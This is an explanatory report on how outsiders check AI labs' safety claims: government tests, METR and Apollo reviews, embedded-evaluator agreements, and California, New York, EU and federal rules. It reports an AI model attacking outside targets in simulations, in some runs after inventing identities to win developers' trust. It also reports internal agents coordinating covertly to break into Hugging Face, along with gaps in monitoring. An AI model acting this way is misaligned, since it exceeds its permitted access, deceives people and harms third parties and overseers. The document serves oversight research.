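In biology, OpenAI and SecureBio appear to have used the same set of virology questions, which is close to an independent repetition. OpenAI measured a score of 55.78%, or 63.11% with refusals counted as correct, and SecureBio measured 57.8% with refusals left out. The figures agree well, so OpenAI's score on that test is probably sound.

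AISI's alignment results are the best example of outsiders finding behavior that a lab's own test did not. OpenAI had planted a tempting but forbidden target in a set of very hard hacking problems. Astra never attacked it, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 55.4% of cases. AISI built a different simulation, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. In some runs it first invented identities and made honest contributions to a software project to win the developers' trust. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in only 2 of 500 runs.

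Both sets of results can be right. OpenAI warns that its test covered only two planted targets and is limited evidence about other tasks. But its summary describes Astra as better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. The 29.2% may come from a different version of the test than the 12% in OpenAI's card, which is another reason to ask for the settings along with the score.

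Outside users see only summaries of Astra's reasoning, and AISI also found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. Anyone relying on them to monitor the model could have missed most of its reasoning.

### Tests by governments and rival labs

A government institute can run the same tests on several companies' models, which makes the results much easier to compare than those in two labs' cards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes AISI's set of 95 cybersecurity tasks. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% on average and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 68.6%, while two other models from the same companies passed about half. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 6% to 51%,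 so outside tests need the same caution as the labs' own.

Outsiders can't necessarily repeat the government's tests either. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* notes that the models in the July incident weren't commercially available in the configurations AISI used. Readers then have to trust AISI instead of the lab, which is still an improvement because AISI doesn't sell the models. But AISI depends on labs for access and often has little time. It couldn't finish its planned tests of how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent.

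Labs can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. A rival has the expertise and no reason to be flattering, but it has a commercial reason to be harsh. The models were already public, so the tests came too late to affect the decision to release them.

### The reasons for withholding details

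Labs withhold details mainly to prevent misuse, avoid spoiling their tests and protect trade secrets. Each reason justifies withholding the details in some rows of the checklist much better than in others.

The risk of misuse is a strong reason to keep the content of dangerous tests private. OpenAI won't name the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because their makers may not have fixed the flaws yet. It also keeps its detailed bioweapon scenarios private, though it showed them to selected outsiders for comment. But publishing the name of the checkpoint, the number of attempts, and whether the safeguards were on would not help a terrorist.

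Astra's results show that published tests become less reliable once their contents reach a model's training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from its training data instead. OpenAI then built a version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra's success rate was at most 31.5%. The two tests give credit slightly differently, and the newer flaws may be harder, so the gap doesn't measure memory alone. Still, it is a good reason to keep questions private while a test is in use, though a much weaker one after the lab retires the test, unless the questions themselves are dangerous.

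Trade secrets are probably the main obstacle to outsiders checking the self-improvement verdict. The 41 faults come from OpenAI's unpublished research, and rivals would like to see them. But OpenAI could explain how it chose the threshold, and what a model would have to do to cross it, without revealing any of the code.

Outsiders can also check confidential material without it being made public. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. An outside team could score Astra's 41 answers under a similar agreement. Or it could collect new faults from another organisation's research code and have Astra debug those. The second test wouldn't confirm the 78.05%, but it would provide independent evidence of whether Astra can do the work, without OpenAI having to share any secrets.

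## Whether access inside a lab makes an outside check independent

Outside researchers who scored Astra's answers under a confidentiality agreement would learn more than any reader of the system card, but they would depend on OpenAI for the evidence and perhaps for permission to publish. Labs have given outsiders much more access since 2025, but usually on conditions like these. An evaluator who works inside a lab isn't independent if the lab sets her questions, pays her or edits her report, though an evaluator with no ties to the lab may not know very much, even if she can publish whatever she likes.

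### From reading the report to questioning the staff

METR, the nonprofit that measures models' time horizons, began with much less access than it has now. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes METR's early statement that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it some non-public access and free computing for informal tests before release. METR did not yet have formal arrangements with any of them.

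In October 2025, METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report, a document in which the company assesses how dangerous its own models are. The report covered sabotage, meaning a model working against the people in charge of it. METR read internal documents, got written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on evidence readers couldn't see. But for many claims it had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith, and its methods wouldn't have been reliable if the company had wanted to manipulate the review.

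METR (2026) also read the unredacted version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 for its March 2026 review. It assessed how much Anthropic had cut and whether the stated reasons were good. Ordinary readers can't tell whether a redacted passage hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result, so it helps if someone outside the company has read it.

The May review covered a chapter on the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review of the report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

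All of these reviews start from Anthropic's own argument, so a reviewer who goes through the company's report chapter by chapter may never look for a danger that the report leaves out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, takes a different approach and covers four companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally and how fast its models were improving. METR assessed the companies rather than particular models, and it plans to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not a release is imminent.

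The companies kept some control over what the public learned. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could go into the public report. A reader who finds little about one company's monitoring therefore can't tell whether METR had little to report or the company refused permission.

The terms didn't improve steadily either. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post about it, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top. OpenAI approved the post even though METR wrote in it that the main measurement depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. So the company wasn't blocking everything awkward, but outsiders can't know what an earlier draft contained.

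### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members from METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both safety nonprofits, went to OpenAI to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

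The three researchers had six days to review a large amount of material. Their August report described about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Reading 70,000 items at one minute each would take nearly 1,200 hours, while three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180. The team therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability it called "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details.

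Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, says it was "not exactly a complete study". That's fair, but without it the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

The incident also strengthened the case for giving outsiders access before a model is finished. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught it. An outside tester usually gets a finished model shortly before release and runs it in her own environment. The attack on Hugging Face happened during OpenAI's own test and involved a large group of agents that had found a way to communicate. Harm of this kind may already have happened by the time an outsider receives the final checkpoint. METR had argued more generally in January 2025 that testing before release isn't an adequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

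Tests of finished models are still useful. In AISI's simulations, Astra sometimes attacked outside targets, which is a warning about the same sort of behaviour. But such tests can't show what a company's agents did last month, or whether anyone there noticed.

Outside researchers have also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

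### How much the auditor takes on trust

Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which can roughly grade these arrangements. Current practice reaches AAL-1 at most, where an audit lasts a limited time and still relies heavily on trust. AAL-2 gives auditors more access. The two highest levels are not yet achievable, and they lead up to continuous checking that would expose even deliberate deception.

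METR's October 2025 review belongs near the bottom of the AAL scale, since it assumed good faith. An evaluator who can search internal systems herself is in a better position, because if an engineer tells her that the monitors ran throughout a training run, she can check the records. She still couldn't rule out that somebody had hidden a second set of records from her, so even the new agreements that give the most access would fall well short of AAL-4.

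### The agreements of autumn 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators and giving them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same. That month, both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators.

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes the three tiers into which Anthropic sorts its evaluators. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The third adds employee-like access, and METR is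 the only evaluator in it.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as partners. Apollo describes its terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, does the same in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

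| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Under way by 15 October | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Whether models subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts |
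| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | Approved researchers |
| What the lab can redact | Narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Unfavourable findings | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can't cut a finding just because it is unfavourable | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
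| Saying what is missing | METR can publicly object to cuts | Apollo can explain its limits and how cuts affect its conclusions | Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI declined |

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that even METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, its privileged exchanges with lawyers or the architecture of its models. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share these details after an internal review when the stakes are high enough. The six METR staff are also kept separate from colleagues at METR who work with Anthropic on other projects.

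The worry about leaks has some basis. METR reported two security incidents of its own this year. In one, attackers stole a key to some public models, and in the other they systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An outside team that holds the secrets of several labs would be an even more attractive target.

Apollo's scope is narrower than METR's at Anthropic but unusually well defined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that it will assess:

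1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Strong tests don't bring subversion out.
3. Models haven't attempted it while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Each of these claims could turn out to be false, and Apollo will get training records and flagged behaviour that are relevant to them. The claim "below our High threshold" is much harder to test when nobody has explained the threshold.

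METR's deal with OpenAI is smaller than its deal with Anthropic. METR will look for misbehaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results). Within that run, it can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints. There is only a preliminary agreement for a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring. Even if METR assesses the training run well, it could miss dangerous behaviour that a model learned in a different run.

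Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an audit.

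SecureBio is in Anthropic's first tier, so it can't publish without approval. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Outside critics of the CB-2 judgment found no independent assessment in this area, so even a first-tier review would help. Anthropic says it may later give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish.

### What an evaluator can do with a conversation

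The least familiar of these terms covers what Apollo learns by talking to OpenAI employees. Apollo can't publish this information unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. The evaluator can't publish that, but she can ask for the logs and report the gap if they show it. If there are no logs, she can ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn that it wouldn't confirm something, but they may not learn what.

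The rule is defensible because the engineer might be misremembering, and a report that prints rumours would be unfair to the company and less useful to readers. The conversation is still useful as a lead. But requesting an attestation may reveal to OpenAI who has been talking, particularly if only two engineers worked on that monitor. In its proposal of 14 October, which Reuters summarises, METR asks developers to allow private interviews with staff. Employees will probably say less if they know their employer might trace a remark back to them.

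A bigger restriction is that Transluce can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found deception in 1% of tests on a released model and 8% of tests on an internal one, its public report could give only the first figure. OpenAI presumably wants to keep rivals from learning about unreleased models. But the Hugging Face attack came from agents that OpenAI was running internally, so the public most needs an outside view of internal models.

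The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. This lets someone above the company's managers act on the 8%, though readers would have to trust the committee to do so.

### A first test of the redaction rules

On 5 November, METR published two reports on Anthropic from a project that began before Amodei's pledge. Anthropic treats the project as separate from the embedded programme, but the terms are similar enough to show how redaction works in practice.

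Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them.

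One of the main measures was a combined benchmark score that Anthropic calculates. METR estimates that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

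Because the range is so wide, a careful reader would want to look at the other evidence, but she mostly can't. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

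Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing exactly what is driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers move faster, which would increase the risks. This is a better argument for secrecy than most, because the harm he describes is the one METR was there to assess.

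Still, the redactions mean readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is progress, since METR has less reason to bias the answer. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another expert might read it differently if she could see it.

The second report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), concerns Anthropic's August risk report, which METR had also seen in a private version. The review agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

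Outsiders have rarely been able to comment on a lab's "below the threshold" verdicts, but METR could in this case because it had non-public data and the right to disagree in public. "Plausible" is a weaker claim than "wrong", though, and a single case can't show how often access would change a verdict. McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a report on how Anthropic measures up to its safety policy.

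### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, where staff discuss their work (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

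Access to Slack matters because an evaluator can only request documents she knows exist. In a company's internal chat, she might find an argument about a failed test that appears in no report. She could also find private gossip and many trade secrets, so OpenAI has an obvious reason to hesitate.

Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. Each exception is reasonable, but a company could describe almost any important record as intellectual property, so it matters a lot whether evaluators can report how often OpenAI uses the exceptions. Transluce has promised to report this for its own requests.

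OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the access is "deep" and includes some of the company's most sensitive tools. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which gives some support to OpenAI's expectation of deeper relationships, though the two sides haven't settled the details.

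Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners, but he says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the White House accord but not the September promise. His praise and his criticism both seem right. Giving six people training records for four months provides far more access than outsiders had a year earlier, but not the access Altman said they would get.

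### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October, while it was still negotiating with evaluators, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. A spokesperson said they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI fired them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

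The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employee could sincerely want to help an evaluator and still break a legitimate rule about confidential data. A company could enforce such a rule more strictly against people whose conversations it disliked. To tell these apart, someone would need to know what information was shared, what the rule said, and how OpenAI treated others who did the same.

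The dismissals could affect the audits, whatever the reason for them. Balesni wrote that former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that OpenAI will search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but some have probably become more cautious. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back. OpenAI says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors.

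A written rule protecting employees who answer an approved evaluator's questions would help with this. It would also help OpenAI, because staff would know exactly what they may share.

### Small teams and large budgets

METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo will have six at OpenAI. A team of that size can follow a few questions closely but can't watch a whole company, so it matters a great deal who picks the questions. More access may even make the shortage of people worse, as it did in the Hugging Face inquiry, where three people had more records than they could read.

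METR is well funded for a nonprofit. In August it reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. But Anthropic states in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture, a large consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes simulated attacks on the models, assessments of their alignment and tests of their safeguards.

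Accenture could therefore supply the staff that the nonprofits lack, but it has a worse conflict of interest. Anthropic pays it directly for the first phase. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. If Accenture earns more from selling Claude to its clients than from evaluating Claude, a harsh report could cost the company more than the evaluation fee.

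In the same announcement, Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators, which Clubic lists, include not depending on the company financially. A firm as large as Accenture may not need the contract to survive, but it could still want to keep it, along with its share of the joint business.

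The nonprofits have looser ties. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but it acknowledges in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to and free use of their models, which it also relies on for research and engineering. Transluce isn't taking money from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover its computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. An evaluator that studies the newest models would find it hard to continue if it fell out with the few companies that make them, even if they don't pay it.

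David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and others doubt that METR is independent of Anthropic. They point to the company's links with the AI safety movement, from which METR also comes. The November reports are some evidence against their view, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic's risk report in the month the company planned to sell shares to the public. But this evidence is weak, since investors may be pleased to hear that a company is improving its products twice as fast. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards don't work would be a harder test of METR's independence.

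Shared views can bias an evaluator as much as money can, though evaluators who worry about AI may instead look harder for problems. One remedy is to send in several teams with different backgrounds to examine some of the same evidence. OpenAI has chosen four assessors but has mostly given them different questions, so readers will learn little from their reports about whether one assessor would have caught another's mistake.

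The labs also choose who assesses them. OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible when people will handle secret models, but it also lets a lab reject reviewers it considers difficult. Evaluators who want to be invited back therefore have a reason to avoid seeming difficult.

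Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators place examiners inside it to spot dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic admits that the parallel isn't perfect. The biggest difference is that a regulator sends the examiners into a bank, whereas Anthropic invited METR.

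## Whether outside checks of labs should be voluntary or required by law

Anthropic could presumably decline to invite METR again. President Trump seems content with voluntary arrangements like this. CNBC (2026) reports that he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let the companies regulate themselves.

One better argument for voluntary checks is that they can start sooner. Anthropic had METR working about a month after Amodei's pledge. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on AI auditors three days before the pledge, but the state has until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as one. Another argument is that there is no agreement on what an audit should contain. Anthropic said in September that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A law that required today's tests might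 force labs to keep running them after models had learned to recognise them.

But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI opposes legislation on these grounds. Both backed two California bills on auditors, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

The argument for requiring outside checks by law is that a lab that sets the terms of its own inspection can narrow or end it. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes government-licensed auditors and helped draft a federal bill to create them. He told CNBC that evaluators who depend on labs for revenue have a reason to "start rubber-stamping stuff". Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a government-backed body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

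The lack of a standard is a good reason not to write a pass mark into law, but a much weaker reason not to require honesty, records or access. A government could make OpenAI keep the logs of its debugging test and show them to an inspector without deciding what score is safe.

### What the rules require

A law can help readers of a system card by giving someone the means to check it, or by punishing the company for lying in it. The main rules do rather little of either.

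| Rule | Who is covered | Who checks | What becomes public | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, in force) | Developers of very large models, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and their results | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California, signed September 2026) | Auditors; no lab has to hire one | The state vets auditors | Criteria for auditors, and a registry | An auditor can lose its designation |
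| RAISE Act (New York, from 1 January 2027) | Large developers, again above $500 million | A new state office; the Attorney General can sue | Information about safety protocols | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission, and outside evaluators under the code | Summaries, where the risks call for them | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
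| White House accord (29 September 2026) | The companies that signed | An auditor or evaluator that the company picks | Whatever the company chooses | None |

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, which requires independent audits every year from 2028.

### California's ban on false statements

SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to build (Glassman, *California's SB 53*). The law's main text requires a large developer to publish, with each new model, summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). A system card that contains all this meets the requirement.

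A lab that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply with the law by saying so. The law also doesn't require a lab to disclose the checkpoint, the prompts or the number of attempts, so it wouldn't help a reader repeat OpenAI's tests of Astra.

SB 53 does more about lying, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. If Anthropic turned out to be wrong that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the error alone wouldn't break the law, which exempts statements that were "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". But a statement has to meet both conditions, so a company that sincerely believed its verdict after careless testing could still be liable.

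To prove that, the Attorney General would need evidence from inside the company. SB 53 lets labs redact trade secrets and security details from the documents they publish, but they have to describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. That would help an investigator who needs a redacted passage, but this section of the law doesn't generally require labs to keep test logs that were never part of those documents.

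The penalty is also small. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025) puts the maximum at $1 million per violation. Amendments cut that maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A $1 million fine would do little to deter a lab that stood to gain $1 billion by hiding a dangerous result, even if the lab were certain to get caught. The state would have to prove 1,000 violations at the maximum fine to cancel the gain, though bad publicity could add to the lab's losses.

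The same penalty applies if a large developer breaks its own safety framework. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Vague commitments, such as a statement that the company "may consider" a pause, are also hard to break.

The public learns least about models that labs use only internally, like some of those in the Hugging Face attack. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks of this internal use, every three months by default. But the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) notes that these summaries are exempt from public-records requests, as are reports of safety incidents. The state will publish anonymised annual summaries from January 2027.

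### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said the Attorney General could sue large developers for making false statements or failing to file required reports. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish its own annual reports. Readers might then learn about a lab from a source other than the lab itself, depending on what the office gets to see.

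Illinois goes further by requiring an outside check. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required independent audits from 2030, but amendments removed that requirement, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

Requiring an annual audit takes away a lab's choice about whether to have one, but Freedman's worry about rubber-stamping remains if the lab still picks and pays the auditor. An annual audit can also come too late. OpenAI rated Astra below High for self-improvement, then rated its successor High within months, so an annual auditor might not have checked one of those ratings until long after the model's release.

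### The European Union can test a model itself

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model directly if the company's documents aren't enough to show whether the company complies, or to investigate a serious risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand technical access, including to source code. In principle, its experts could have Astra debug the 41 private faults and see whether they also get 78%.

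Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that refuses access or gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether on purpose or through negligence. A misleading sentence in a public system card is not by itself one of those grounds. But the Commission can ask for the documents the sentence is based on, and the company would then have to answer truthfully or risk a fine.

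For a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine is $1.5 billion, which is more than the $1 billion gain in the example. But the fine alone would deter the lab only if the chance of getting caught were above two thirds. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2026, so it has had little time to show how it will use them.

The code of practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or they searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The first exception has the same weakness as a system card that relies on an older model's assessment. Signatories send their full reports to the Commission and publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce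 the risks. The public therefore depends on the Commission to read the full reports critically.

### The White House accord

The one-page accord that Trump presented on 29 September encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable and listed Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the signatories. A signatory that published a false safety report or dismissed its evaluators would face no penalty under the accord.

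The accord may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its embedded assessments "support our commitments" under the accord. But about two weeks before he signed it, Altman had promised to let evaluators in, so OpenAI might well have arranged the assessments anyway.

### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would put independent audits into federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a broader draft in June. Obernolte introduced the bill on 23 July with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

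Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on 17 September that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said a package of AI bills could be ready for a floor vote in December.

The bill is meant to address the worry that a law would make a bad test permanent. Fathom (2026) explains that companies would have to show "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and that competing licensed auditors would work out how to test for it. The government could revoke a licence if an auditor's work didn't hold up in practice.

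That is a reasonable way to keep methods up to date, but auditors who compete for customers might also compete by being lenient. The threat of losing a licence helps only once someone notices a bad audit, which for a catastrophic risk could be too late. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill might also replace stricter state rules. Trahan's office says the bill would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. If Congress passed it soon, Illinois's audit requirement could disappear before the first audit, and the federal requirement would have to be at least as good to make up for the loss.

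### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments they couldn't break out of. Those assurances are about procedure. The complaint's introduction doesn't dispute any of the test scores or "below the threshold" verdicts that fill most of a system card.

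The caption cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53's ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's own framework, while the unfair-competition law covers misleading business practices in general. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant per violation, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders to change that conduct. At that rate, one defendant would have to commit 400 violations to reach the $1 million that a single violation of SB 53 can cost.

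During the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. That figure comes from the company and isn't a count of confirmed attacks. But the state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, so a legal power to demand records doesn't guarantee that an investigator gets them quickly.

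An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company has engaged constructively with California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office, and that his suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the suit's claims.

A few days earlier, Public Citizen and three other groups had sued OpenAI and four of its competitors under the same unfair-competition law. Their suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), asks for a court order rather than SB 53's penalties, which private groups can't collect.

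### Who counts as an auditor, and what they audit

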